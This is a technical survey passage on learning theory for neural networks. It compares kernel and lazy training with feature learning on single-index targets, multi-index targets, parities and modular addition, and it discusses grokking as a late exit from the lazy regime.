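Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, applied the same eigenvalue formula to real images. They predicted the test error of kernel regression at each sample size on CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet without computing a kernel matrix. Their predictions used only the covariance matrix of the images and a decomposition of the target into Hermite polynomials along that matrix's principal directions. They proved the formula for Gaussian inputs in two limiting cases,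 and for images it is an approximation that works well in practice.

The formula implies that how hard a function is to learn depends on the variance of the input directions it uses, as well as on its degree. Suppose that one direction holds 30% of the variance and another holds 0.1%. Ignoring constants that depend on the degree, the cube of the first direction has an eigenvalue of 0.027 and a linear function of the second has 0.001, so regression learns the cubic function first. Karkada and colleagues also found that fully connected networks trained outside the lazy regime learned polynomials of CIFAR-5m in the order the formula predicts, so input structure matters for full training too.

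### Keeping the second-order term

Structured inputs reduce the base d. Another way to lower the cost is to reduce the exponent by letting the neurons move further than lazy training allows. Bai and Lee (2019), in *Beyond Linearization*, studied a regime in which the second-order term of the Taylor expansion dominates instead of the first. If neuron i moves by bᵢ from its starting weights wᵢ, these two terms are

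(1/√m) Σᵢ aᵢσ′(wᵢ·x)(bᵢ·x) and (1/2√m) Σᵢ aᵢσ″(wᵢ·x)(bᵢ·x)².

In lazy training, each neuron moves by about m^(−1/2), so the first-order term has size about 1 and the second-order term about m^(−1/2). If each neuron instead moves by about m^(−1/4), the second-order term has size about 1, but the first-order term can be as large as m^(1/4). To suppress the first-order term, Bai and Lee multiply each bᵢ by a random sign. Its contributions then mostly cancel, which reduces it to about m^(−1/4). The second-order term does not change, because it contains bᵢ squared. With 10,000 neurons, each one moves by about 0.1 instead of 0.01, and the first-order term is about a tenth of the second-order term.

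Their training method minimises the loss averaged over these random signs, plus a penalty on how far the neurons move. The loss is not convex, but if the width is at least some polynomial in d and the inverse accuracy, any point where the gradient is zero and no direction curves downwards has a loss close to that of the best second-order model. Variants of gradient descent that escape saddle points can therefore train the network. The proof needs an activation with a smoothly varying second derivative, such as max(u, 0)³, so it does not cover ReLU.

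For the target (β·x)^l, with inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere, Bai and Lee's sample bound for the second-order model is about a factor of d smaller than the standard bound for the tangent kernel. For the target's values to have typical size 1, β must have length about √d. The tangent-kernel bound is then of order d^l, and the second-order bound is of order d^(l−1). At d = 100 and l = 3, that is 10⁴ samples instead of 10⁶, up to constants and logarithms.

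Bai and Lee caution that this compares two upper bounds, so the kernel might do better than its bound. The sample theorem of Ghorbani and colleagues rules that out for evenly spread inputs. When the target is the product of two coordinates that each equal +1 or −1, the tangent kernel was already known to need at least order d² samples, while about d are enough for the second-order model.

The saving arises because each neuron contributes the rank-one matrix bᵢbᵢᵀ, so the penalty on the bᵢ favours a few strong directions, as weight decay does in quadratic networks. Bai and Lee's bound loses some or all of its advantage if the inputs are far from evenly spread.

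The same construction works for the k-th term of the expansion, with random factors in place of the signs. Each neuron moves by about m^(−1/(2k)), or 0.32 for k = 4 and 10,000 neurons. For large n and targets of degree at least k, the sample bound improves on the tangent kernel's by a factor of d^(k−1). Bai and Lee analyse what these higher-order models can express and how they generalise, but not whether training can find them. At every order, the factor σ^(k)(wᵢ·x) still depends on the random starting weights, so part of each feature stays fixed throughout training.

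## A target that depends on one direction

The target (β·x)^l depends on the input only through the number β·x. It is an example of a single-index model, a target of the form f*(x) = g(u·x), where u is a unit vector and g is a function of one variable. One neuron with weight vector u and activation g represents such a target exactly. For a given g, the only unknown is the direction u, and Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) prove in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* that brute-force search finds it from about d samples. Lazy training has to build g(u·x) out of features that point in random directions.

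### One ReLU neuron against exponentially many features

Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, first consider approximating a linear target u·x with a linear combination of m random linear features wᵢ·x. If m is at most d/2, then with overwhelming probability every such combination has a mean squared error of at least 1/4. This is because the wᵢ span a random subspace of dimension at most d/2, and u is very unlikely to lie near it.

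Their main result concerns a ReLU neuron with a bias, max(w·x + b, 0), on standard Gaussian inputs. The weight vector w has length d³, and b is at most 6d⁴ + 1 in size. The model is a weighted sum of m features drawn without knowledge of the target, with coefficients of size at most C. For some such b, a mean squared error of 1/50 or less requires

mC ≥ exp(cd)/(200d⁴),

where the constant c does not depend on d. Either the number of features or the size of the coefficients has to be exponential in d.

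The theorem has two versions. If the features depend on x only through a random first layer with no preferred direction, the bound holds for every direction of w. This case includes networks of any depth in which only the output weights train. For other features, including the tangent features of a ReLU network and the functions K(x, xᵢ) of a kernel method, Yehudai and Shamir prove that the bound holds for at least one direction of w.

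The proof replaces the neuron with a function that is easier to analyse.

1. Add up 6d² + 1 ReLU pieces and a constant to make a zigzag ψ that moves between −1 and 1 with period 4.
2. Apply it to w·x, where w has length d and a random direction. Since w·x has standard deviation d, at d = 100 the zigzag completes about 25 periods per standard deviation. The ups and downs cancel so well that any fixed feature has an exponentially small correlation with ψ(w·x), averaged over directions.
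3. The whole model's inner product with the zigzag is then at most mC times an exponentially small number. The zigzag has a mean square of at least 1/6, so the model explains almost none of it unless mC is exponentially large.
4. If the features could fit every ReLU piece closely, they could fit the zigzag too. At least one piece is therefore out of reach, and multiplying it by d² gives the target neuron.

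Yehudai and Shamir conjecture that the restriction on the coefficients is unnecessary.

### Why one bound is exponential and the other polynomial

The degree-by-degree theorems of Ghorbani and colleagues also apply to a single neuron σ(u·x) with any fixed direction u, and the remaining error is the part of σ above the highest degree the model can fit. The number of neurons needed for any fixed accuracy therefore grows as a power of d, not exponentially.

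The two results apply to different accuracies. Yehudai and Shamir allow a constant squared error of 1/50, but their target grows with d. A ReLU neuron's output scales with its weights and bias, so dividing w and b by d³ gives a target with a unit weight vector and an allowed squared error of 1/(50d⁶), which is 2 × 10⁻⁸ at d = 10.

The part of a ReLU neuron above degree l shrinks roughly as l^(−3/2), so an error of order d⁻⁶ takes polynomials of degree far greater than d, and the number of such polynomials is exponential in d. Ghorbani and colleagues hold the accuracy fixed while d grows, so the degree they need stays fixed too. Yehudai and Shamir note that their bound does not contradict results on learning polynomials, because a low-degree polynomial cannot express a ReLU neuron with large weights.

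Another difference that Ghorbani and colleagues list is that Yehudai and Shamir's target is chosen by an adversary who knows the random weights. That is too harsh on the theorems as stated above, in which the target is fixed before the features are drawn.

### How large the leftover error is

The table below gives the share of each target's mean square that the neural-tangent model cannot fit at d = 100. A single neuron with the right activation represents each of the three targets exactly. The values hold only if the neural-tangent model's own activation has a nonzero component of every degree, as the shifted ReLU does.

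| Width m | Highest degree fitted | ReLU neuron | z³ − 3z | z⁴ − 6z² + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 1 | 18% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 to 10⁴ | 2 | 2.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 10⁴ to 10⁶ | 3 | 2.3% | 0 | 100% |
| 10⁶ to 10⁸ | 4 | 0.9% | 0 | 0 |

As before, the boundaries between the rows are orders of growth. For the ReLU neuron, a constant prediction leaves 68% of the error, while a lazy network with a few thousand neurons removes nearly all of it. Someone who trained both models on this target and looked only at the test error could easily conclude that lazy training is good enough. For the cubic, the same lazy network is no better than a constant.

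The gap is therefore small for ReLU neurons unless high accuracy matters, and largest for pure high-degree functions. Most functions g lie in between, with a low-degree part that lazy training learns easily and a remainder that is harder to learn.

### Finding the direction with one sample at a time

As Ghorbani and colleagues point out, gradient descent on a single neuron learns the target σ(u·x) efficiently, so there is also a gap between the two kinds of training. The number of samples gradient descent needs to learn a target g(u·x) depends on g, sometimes heavily.

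Write g in normalised Hermite polynomials as Σⱼ sⱼhⱼ, and train a neuron g(w·x) with a unit weight vector w. Let q = w·u be its correlation with the true direction. By the averaging rule that turned a network's loss into tensor problems, the mean squared error with unlimited data is

2 Σⱼ sⱼ²(1 − q^j).

At a random start, q is about 1/√d in size, so only its lowest power matters. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, call the degree of that power the information exponent k. For a single-index target, k is the lowest degree, not counting the constant, in the Hermite expansion of g. It is 1 for ReLU, 2 for z² and 3 for z³ − 3z. It is only 1 for z³, whose Hermite expansion has a linear term, so a small change to the activation can change the difficulty a lot.

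Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, give a short estimate of the cost.

- The useful part of the gradient, along u, has size q^(k−1), or about d^(−(k−1)/2).
- The gradient from one sample has length about √d, nearly all of it noise. Its correlation with u is therefore about d^(−k/2).
- Averaging over n samples raises this correlation to √n·d^(−k/2).
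- A random vector already has a correlation of 1/√d, so the gradient helps only if n is at least about d^(k−1).

For z³ − 3z at d = 100, a single gradient has a correlation of about 0.001, and it takes 10,000 samples to raise this to 0.1.

Ben Arous and colleagues prove the corresponding result for online stochastic gradient descent, which uses each sample once. Up to logarithmic factors, it finds u with d samples for k = 1 or 2 and d^(k−1) samples for k ≥ 3, and it fails with fewer. The guarantee assumes that q is positive at the start, which happens with probability one half. When k ≥ 2, the algorithm uses nearly all of the samples to reach a correlation clearly above zero. It then needs on the order of d more samples to find u, or about 1% of the total for the cubic at d = 100.

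For a target with a single degree, online gradient descent reduces the number of samples by only one factor of d compared with lazy training. The reduction is much larger when g has terms of several degrees, because gradient descent learns the direction from the lowest-degree term and then needs few additional samples to fit the others.

### One large step on the first layer

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, use this in a network that does not know g. Their ReLU network starts as the zero function, by symmetrised initialisation. Training has three stages:

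1. Subtract the best constant and linear fit from the labels.
2. Take one large gradient step on the first layer, with weight decay set so that it cancels the starting weights exactly. Only the gradient is left.
3. Draw new random biases and fit the output weights, with weight decay.

The step works because of what the gradient looks like at the start. For neuron j, with unlimited data, it is

−2aⱼHwⱼ/√(2π), plus terms of order 1/d,

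where H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the target. With one relevant direction, H is a multiple of uuᵀ, so Hwⱼ points along u or −u for every neuron. After the step, all of the neurons look at the input through u·x, and the last stage is a regression in one variable.

The leading term has size 1/√d and the sampling noise has size √(d/n), so the leading term exceeds the noise once n is above d². The full theorem allows a polynomial of degree l that depends on r directions, called a multi-index model. Learning it with a network takes about d²r + d·r^l samples and r^l neurons, while a kernel method needs d^l samples. With one direction, d = 100 and l = 6, the network needs on the order of 10⁴ samples and the kernel method 10¹².

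The condition is that H has rank r. For a single direction, this means g must have a degree-two part, which excludes z³ − 3z. A pure cubic would need about d³ samples for its part of the gradient to stand out in a single step, which is no fewer than kernel regression needs. For targets that violate the condition, Damian and colleagues argue that any gradient method on the squared loss needs at least d^(l/2) samples. They stress that this step of the argument is heuristic because it treats random sampling errors as if an adversary had chosen them.

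They also ran the comparison at d = 10, on a target with half of its mean square in degree two and half in degree four. Networks of width 100 and 1,000 trained with their method reached nearly zero excess error. Random features and the linearised network fitted the quadratic half and stalled at an error of one half. At width 1,000 the linearised network has more than enough tangent features for the 715 quartic coefficients, so it probably stalled because it had too few samples.

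In a second experiment, they trained the first layer on a target of this kind, then refitted only the output weights to a pure cubic along the same direction. When the first stage used at least d² samples, a few samples of the cubic were enough for a better-than-trivial fit, because the first layer had already learned the direction from the easier target. A kernel method starting from scratch needs about d³ samples.

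*High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) studies one gradient step with far fewer samples, in the limit where n, d and m all grow in proportion. In this limit, the usual fixed kernels can learn at most the linear part of the target. The first gradient is close to a rank-one matrix that points towards this linear part, so the method needs a target with an information exponent of 1.

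Whether the new features can beat the best linear model depends on the step size. If it stays constant as m grows, each neuron remains close to where it started, and the new features improve on the random ones but cannot beat the best linear model, even after any fixed number of steps. With a step size of order √m, which is the scale of the maximal-update parametrisation, they can beat it.

Ba and colleagues prove the clearest separation for a network and a target that both use the error function, erf. The linear part of erf(z) holds 91% of its mean square, so fixed kernels have an error of at least the remaining 9%. After one large step, the network's error is of order d/n, which falls below that floor once n is a large enough multiple of d. The theorem bounds the error by ten times a quantity that measures how poorly the stepped neurons imitate g, plus terms that vanish as n/d grows. That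 quantity is zero when both activation and target are erf, but for most other pairs they expect one step to be too few.

### Labels that carry more than their correlation

The information exponent limits methods that use the label only by multiplying it with a function of the input x. The gradient of the squared loss uses the label this way when each sample is new. But the label can carry information about u that appears in these products only when the function of x has a high degree.

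The target y = z³ − 3z, where z = u·x, has a local maximum of 2 at z = −1 and a local minimum of −2 at z = 1, so a label above 2 can only come from an input with z > 2, and a label below −2 only from one with z < −2. We can therefore replace each label with +1 if it is above 2, −1 if it is below −2, and 0 otherwise, which leaves about 4.6% of samples with a non-zero label. The expected value of the new label times x is 0.108u. Averaging over n samples adds noise of length √(0.046d/n), which matches the length of the signal at about n = 4d. At d = 100, the average over 4,000 samples has a correlation of about 0.95 with u. Online gradient descent needs on the order of 10⁴ samples to first reach a useful correlation, and lazy training needs 10⁶ to learn anything.

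Damian and colleagues (2024) define the generative exponent k* as the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. Equivalently, k* is the lowest degree j ≥ 1 for which the average of hⱼ(z), given the label, is not always zero. According to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a polynomial g has k* = 2 if it is even and 1 otherwise, whatever its degree. Damian and colleagues prove that efficient algorithms in two broad classes need about d^(k*/2) samples when k* is above 2, and they give an algorithm that succeeds with about that many.

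Gradient descent can transform the labels by itself if it uses a sample twice. While the network's output is still near zero, a step on the sample (x, y) moves a neuron's weights by an amount proportional to ηyσ′(w·x)x. This changes the neuron's input w·x on the same sample by an amount proportional to ηyσ′(w·x)‖x‖². Since ‖x‖² is about d, the change is of order one when η is of order 1/d. The next gradient on this sample contains σ′ at the shifted input, which is a non-linear function of y. On a fresh sample, the shift is smaller by a factor of about √d, because two random inputs are nearly perpendicular.

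The learning rate also matters in this argument, because a much smaller η makes the shift negligible. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) establishes such a transition. With suitable hyperparameters, gradient descent that reuses batches learns any polynomial g(u·x) from about d samples, up to logarithmic factors. Otherwise, the information exponent again determines how many samples are needed. For general g, two passes over each sample bring the number needed to d^(k*−1), or d if that is larger.

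This left a gap between d^(k*−1) and the optimal d^(k*/2) for k* above 2. Chen and colleagues closed it in 2026 with a gradient-based method for two-layer networks. The method combines a general form of the label transformation with random perturbations of the weights, which strengthen the signal near the start of training. It needs d^(k*/2) samples, up to logarithmic factors, for every k* ≥ 2, and about d for k* = 1. If u has only s non-zero coordinates, with s much smaller than √d, it needs about s^(k*) samples.

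The table compares sample counts, ignoring constant factors and logarithms. The lazy column gives the number of samples at which kernel regression first beats a constant predictor, and the other columns give the number sufficient to find the direction u.

| Target g(z) | k | k* | Lazy training | Online, each sample once | Each sample twice | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | d | d | d | d |
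| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | d³ | d² | d | d |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | d⁴ | d³ | d | d |
| z²·exp(−z²) | 4 | 4 | d⁴ | d³ | d³ | d² |

The ReLU row is less favorable to lazy training than it seems, because with d samples kernel regression learns only the linear part of the target, while full training learns all of it. But the row still shows that full training does not automatically have an advantage in the exponent.

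### Several directions at once

When a target depends on r hidden directions, a network can find some and miss the others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, prove that for most polynomial targets, a two-layer network finds all r directions from about d samples in about d² computing time. Both counts are close to the minimum, and just reading d samples of d numbers takes d² operations. The method trains the first layer for several steps and then trains the output layer on new data.

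From a tiny start, each neuron's weight vector evolves almost independently. Every step multiplies it by the matrix (1/n)Σᵢ ℓᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, where ℓᵢ is the slope of the loss at output zero for label yᵢ. In the hidden directions this matrix has eigenvalues between 1/κ and 1, and in all the others they are noise of size √(d/n). A random start has a share of only 1/√d in each hidden direction, so after T steps the signal exceeds the noise if

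n ≥ κ²d^(1+1/T).

With T = 1, this is the d² of Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi. With three steps (T = 3), it falls to d^(4/3). Too many steps are harmful, because every neuron then aligns with the strongest direction and the weakest direction is lost. The best T grows like the square root of log d.

"About d samples" leaves out a factor that grows more slowly than any power of d but is not small. The full requirement is of order κ²(log d)²·d^(1+2√(log κ/log d)). If the strongest direction is twice as strong as the weakest, the exponent of d is still 1.45 at d = one million. The paper's experiment looks better than the bound. Four neurons with squared activations learned x₁² + ½x₂², up to scale, and the smallest exponent of d that gave enough samples fell towards 1 as d grew.

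A suitable loss function can replace the label transformation. For the squared loss, ℓᵢ is proportional to the label, and the matrix contains no signal for the target h₄(x₁) + h₄(x₂). The Huber loss grows linearly for large errors, which clips large labels and restores the signal. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on this target with both losses at d = 200, 300 and 500, and found that the choice of loss was critical.

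The theorem excludes targets in which some directions can be detected only after the network has learned others. *The Generative Leap* (2025) extends the generative exponent to these targets and describes how gradient-based training finds the directions in stages of very different length. Efficient algorithms can learn nearly all common targets of this kind, including every polynomial, from about d samples, but it is not clear whether ordinary network training can do the same.

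*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the order of growth with an exact constant, in a setting where the numbers of neurons and hidden directions stay fixed while n and d grow at a fixed ratio. Gradient descent first learns the directions in which the gradient is large. Whether it then finds others depends on whether n/d exceeds a threshold, at which the spectrum of the loss's second derivatives changes abruptly. The paper also explains quantitatively how grokking occurs, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

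### Targets on which full training is slow too

The function z²·exp(−z²) has no part of degree one, two or three, and no transformation of the labels creates one. At d = 100, brute-force search would need on the order of 100 samples, the method of Chen and colleagues 10⁴, online gradient descent 10⁶ and lazy training 10⁸. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with this target, the number of samples needed grew roughly as d². Damian and colleagues construct smooth functions with any generative exponent, so for every power of d there is a one-neuron target that no known efficient method can learn with fewer samples than that power. Parities, which multiply several inputs of ±1, are the better-known case of a simple target that is hard to find.

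Such functions are rare. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) calls the ones with k* above 2 extremely fine-tuned. It also finds that when the labels are very noisy, efficient methods can still learn some targets with k* = 2, but for others they need far more samples than are information-theoretically necessary.

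## Parities and modular addition

The parity of k bits is their product, if each bit is +1 or −1. Let the input x consist of d such bits and let S be a set of k positions. The parity on S is

χ_S(x) = the product of xᵢ over all i in S,

which equals +1 if an even number of the chosen bits are −1. Its value depends only on the sum of the chosen bits. The sum has k + 1 possible values, so k + 1 ReLU neurons with biases can represent the parity. The hard part is finding S.

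### Why fixed features miss most parities

Suppose the bits are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. When we multiply the parities on two different sets S and T, each bit in both sets contributes xᵢ² = 1. This leaves the product of the bits in exactly one set, which has mean zero. The C(d, k) parities of k bits are therefore orthogonal functions, each with mean square 1.

Because the parities are perpendicular, the squares of their inner products with any one function of mean square 1 add up to at most 1. As on the sphere, p features fixed in advance therefore capture shares of the parities that total at most p, and the average squared error is at least

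1 − p/C(d, k).

The tensor version of this argument needed an extra step, because rank-one tensors overlap with one another.

With d = 50, the bound gives the following for a neural-tangent model, which has p = 50m parameters:

| Bits k | Number of parities | Neurons needed to fit them all | Average error with 1,000 neurons | ReLU neurons that represent one parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19,600 | at least 392 | no bound | 4 |
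| 4 | 230,300 | at least 4,606 | at least 0.78 | 5 |
| 5 | 2,118,760 | at least 42,376 | at least 0.976 | 6 |
| 6 | 15,890,700 | at least 317,814 | at least 0.997 | 7 |

The same bound limits kernel regression at infinite width, with the number of samples n in place of p. For k = 5, even 100,000 samples leave an average error of at least 0.95. In principle, few samples are needed to identify S, since each label eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates. After 31 samples, the expected number of wrong sets that still fit the data is about 0.001.

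### Two bits among many

The smallest interesting case is k = 2, and Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied a rotated version of it in *Regularization Matters*. The first two coordinates are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) when the label is +1, and (0, 1) or (0, −1) when it is −1. The other d − 2 coordinates are random bits unrelated to the label. The label equals (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), a product of two numbers that are each +1 or −1. Four ReLU neurons can represent it as |x₁| − |x₂|.

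With fewer than order d² samples, every predictor built from the tangent kernel of a two-layer ReLU network provably misclassifies a constant fraction of new inputs. This holds even at infinite width and for any choice of the n coefficients, where n is the number of samples. For the network itself, when a small penalty on the squared weights is added to the logistic loss, the global minimum has a classification error of at most order √(d/n), so order d samples are enough. For d = 1,000, constant factors aside, the kernel needs at least a million samples, while a thousand are enough for the network.

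The penalty favours networks that separate the classes by a wide margin relative to the size of their weights, and the four informative neurons do this best. The kernel spreads its weight over infinitely many random features and cannot concentrate it on those four neurons. It fits the training labels largely by using the noise bits.

The network result is about the global minimum and doesn't show that stochastic gradient descent reaches it. Wei and colleagues prove separately that a noisy form of gradient descent finds the global minimum in a polynomial number of steps, but only for infinitely wide networks.

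A short calculation suggests that plain gradient descent can also succeed with about d samples. The average of y·xxᵀ has diagonal entries ½ for the first coordinate and −½ for the second, and is zero everywhere else. Estimating it from n samples adds noise of size about √(d/n), so the two informative directions stand out once n is a large enough multiple of d. A neuron with a smooth activation and tiny starting weights grows along the strong directions of this matrix, as in Zhang and colleagues' analysis of multi-index models.

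### Inputs that reveal the relevant bits

For larger k, the first guarantees for gradient descent relied on input distributions that make the problem easier. Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, take an odd k and draw half of the inputs uniformly. In the other half, the k relevant bits are all equal, so the label is their common sign. Over the whole mixture, each relevant bit has correlation ½ with the label, and every other bit has none.

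They measure performance by the hinge loss, max(1 − y·g(x), 0), which is 1 for a model that always outputs zero. Consider p fixed features with values between −1 and 1, and output weights of total length at most B. If k is at most d/16, there is a set S for which the loss is at least

½ − √p·B/(√2·2^k).

The whole bound comes from the uniform half of the inputs, so either the number of features or the size of the weights must be exponential in k.

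Gradient descent on a two-layer network does better because of its first step.

1. The network starts as the zero function, so the gradient for each weight is a correlation between the label and that weight's tangent feature.
2. On the easy inputs, this correlation is large for the relevant bits. It is exactly zero for the others in any neuron whose starting weights on the relevant bits sum to zero.
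3. At least one neuron in 14√k, or about 4% for k = 3, ends up looking at the input almost only through the sum of the relevant bits.
4. The remaining steps barely move the first layer and fit the output weights, which is a nearly convex problem.

The guarantee is asymptotic. With m neurons, the bound on the loss contains terms of order k⁸/√m and mk/√d. If all constants are 1 and k = 3, getting both terms below 0.1 takes about 4 billion neurons and an input dimension of about 10²².

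Their experiment trained a ReLU network of realistic size, with 512 hidden neurons, to tell whether the sum of a strip of handwritten MNIST digits was even or odd. With one digit, the network was only slightly better than linear models. With three digits, it reached almost 80% accuracy, while random features and a linearised version of the network barely beat chance.

### Does the tangent kernel need a head start?

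In both examples, the inputs contain an easy signal. In *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels*, Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021) asked whether full training can succeed when the tangent kernel has no advantage over a constant output of zero. They use labels of ±1 and half the squared error, so the zero predictor has a loss of 0.5. A model's edge is how far its loss falls below 0.5.

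Suppose the network starts as the zero function, and gradient descent succeeds even if each gradient estimate is off by up to τ. Let C bound the size of the network's gradient and output. The gradient at the start must have length at least τ. Otherwise zero would be a valid estimate and training might never move. Moving the linearised model a distance s against this gradient lowers its loss by at least sτ − s²C²/2. At s = τ/C² this is

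τ²/(2C²),

so the tangent kernel has at least this edge. Estimating the gradient to accuracy τ takes about C²/τ² samples, so a network that needs 10,000 samples per step guarantees an edge of only 0.00005.

The edge can be this small. In one construction, a small fraction of the inputs have bits biased towards +1, and the rest are uniform. One gradient step on a purpose-built network reaches zero loss, but for some parity, no modest set of fixed features gets the loss much below 0.5. Malach and colleagues also trained an ordinary ReLU network with 128 neurons on parities of 7 out of 128 bits. It learned the parity when a fraction of the inputs had this bias, although the best predictor in the tangent kernel could hardly beat 0.5.

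If the network's starting output is not zero, the tangent kernel can lose even its tiny edge. Malach and colleagues construct inputs for which S can be read from the bits' averages, although no single bit is correlated with the label. Their network starts with an output of −1 on every input, so the first training step pushes the output up on all of them. The weights of the bits in S grow four times as much as the others, and a built-in module then computes the parity of the selected bits. The tangent kernel at the start of training has an edge of exactly zero.

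### Uniform bits are expensive for full training too

With uniform bits, the first gradient carries very little signal. For a weight on a relevant bit, it is the correlation of σ′(w·x) with a parity of the other k − 1 relevant bits. There are C(d, k−1) parities of that size, and for ReLU the squares of their correlations with σ′(w·x) add up to at most 1. A typical correlation is therefore no larger than 1/√C(d, k−1), or about 0.002 for d = 50 and k = 5. Averaging over n samples leaves noise of about 1/√n, so the signal becomes detectable at around 230,000 samples. For large d, the number of samples needed is of order d^(k−1), a factor of d fewer than kernel regression needs.

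In the terms used for single-index models, the parity's information exponent is k. Transforming the labels made the cubic z³ − 3z much easier to learn, but it cannot help here because the label takes only two values, so any function of it is a constant plus a multiple of the label.

A second theorem of Malach and colleagues implies that this difficulty is not specific to two-layer networks. If gradient descent learns every parity for a known input distribution, then a fixed kernel with about as many features as steps times parameters predicts all of them better than chance. Its features are the tangent features at every point that training would visit if all the labels were zero. The counting bound limits how much better than chance such a kernel can do. On uniform bits, the number of steps, the number of parameters or the precision of the gradients must therefore grow as a power of d, with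 an exponent proportional to k. A trained network can represent a parity with k + 1 neurons, but gradient descent still takes a long time to find it.

### Modular addition and delayed generalisation

While a network learns a sparse parity, its loss can stay flat even though its weights are improving. In modular addition, the training loss falls early, but performance on new inputs improves much later.

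In modular addition, the task is to compute (a + b) mod q, the remainder after dividing a + b by q. For q = 31, the answer for 20 and 15 is 4. The network receives a and b as two lists of q entries, each all zeros except for a single 1, and chooses among q answers. Training uses some of the q² possible inputs. In 2022, Power and colleagues found that small transformers can fit their training examples on such tasks long before they generalise, a delay known as grokking.

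In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) explain why a network in the lazy regime fails at modular addition. Gradient descent from independent random weights doesn't use the order of the numbers, so relabeling them doesn't change how well the network learns. A kernel with the same symmetry must do equally well on addition and on every relabeled version of it, and there are too many versions for combinations of a limited set of functions K(x, xᵢ) to approximate them all.

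They prove that when the training set contains less than a certain constant fraction of all possible data points, the expected squared error of such a kernel is at least half that of the zero predictor. They also prove that the tangent kernel of a two-layer network with squared activations can fit the training data exactly at a width of about n/q, up to logarithmic factors. Below that fraction, a lazy network of this width therefore memorises the training data without generalising.

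The features that solve the task are waves. If ω is a multiple of 2π/q, a squared activation can produce

(cos ωa + cos ωb)² = cos² ωa + cos² ωb + cos ω(a+b) + cos ω(a−b).

The third term depends only on the sum modulo q, and other neurons can cancel the other terms. Mohamadi and colleagues build an exact solution this way with 8q neurons and weights of size at most 1. They prove that any network generalises from far fewer samples if it fits the training data and its largest weight is close to the minimum. The table compares the two regimes for q = 113, without constants and logarithms.

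| Task | Possible data points | Samples needed by the kernel | Samples sufficient with small weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression: is a + b equal to c modulo q? | q³ = 1,442,897 | a constant fraction of q³ | q² = 12,769 |
| Classification: which c is it? | q² = 12,769 | a constant fraction of q² | q^(5/3) ≈ 2,600 |

In classification, the gap is only a factor of q^(1/3), or about 5. The classification result uses a wide margin relative to the largest weight as its criterion, while the kernel bound concerns squared error. A model can have a large squared error and still rank the right answer first, and Mohamadi and colleagues leave open whether a similar bound holds for the error rate. They also show in experiments, but do not prove, that gradient descent finds solutions with small weights.

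### Grokking as a late exit from the lazy regime

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) proposed that the delay in grokking is the time a network takes to leave the lazy regime. The network first fits the training data with its starting features, as kernel regression would. If training continues, the features change and the test error falls.

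Their simplest example uses the target ½(β·x)² instead of an arithmetic task, and the neurons have the activation u + εu²/2. At initialization, the kernel's eigenvalue is about 1/d for linear functions and 2ε/d² for quadratic ones. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, kernel regression would need about 50,000 samples, while a network that learns the direction β needs far fewer. With a sample size between these two, the network first fits the labels with linear functions, and the test error rises. The error falls once the weights turn towards β.

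Kumar and colleagues give three conditions for a delay:

- the starting kernel suits the target badly;
- there are enough samples for the network to generalise eventually, but too few for the test loss to follow the training loss;
- training starts in the lazy regime.

They tested the first condition by using eigenvectors of the starting kernel matrix as labels. The network generalised immediately with the top eigenvector, late with the 70th, and never with the 100th.

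For the third condition, they varied the output scale α, which Chizat and colleagues used to control laziness. A larger α lengthened the delay and a small enough α removed it, on the quadratic target, on MNIST and in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. Changing the size of the starting weights had the same effect, which explains an earlier observation that large starting weights cause grokking.

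Other explanations attribute grokking to weight decay, which slowly shrinks the weights until the network reaches a simpler solution. Kumar and colleagues found a counterexample on modular addition with q = 23, where plain gradient descent without weight decay still showed delayed generalization, and the weights grew during training. They concede that their theory predicts neither the time of the transition nor the exact number of samples, and that the role of optimisers such as Adam remains poorly understood.

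Mohamadi and colleagues measured the tangent kernel during training on modular addition. It hardly changed until the network had fitted its training data, and then changed by orders of magnitude more. Smaller starting weights closed the gap between training and test accuracy but slowed training.

### What later work adds

Several papers support this account. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses training as a fast phase that approaches the lazy solution, then a slow drift to the feature-learning solution. In *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), rescaling a network's starting weights moves it smoothly between steady learning and grokking. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) attributes grokking to a poor starting point, which can be avoided by lowering the ratio of the weights to the target. But *What Can Grokking Teach Us About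 Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes it as still unclear whether the size of the weights causes the delay or only accompanies it.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, ask why training should move from a memorising solution to a generalising one. They use a measure of how many independent ways there are to change the network's function near a solution. The measure is higher for the memorising solution, and a Bayesian argument favours the solution with the lower value when both fit the data. The argument doesn't predict when training moves from one to the other. In their experiments, the estimated measure tracked the onset of generalisation.

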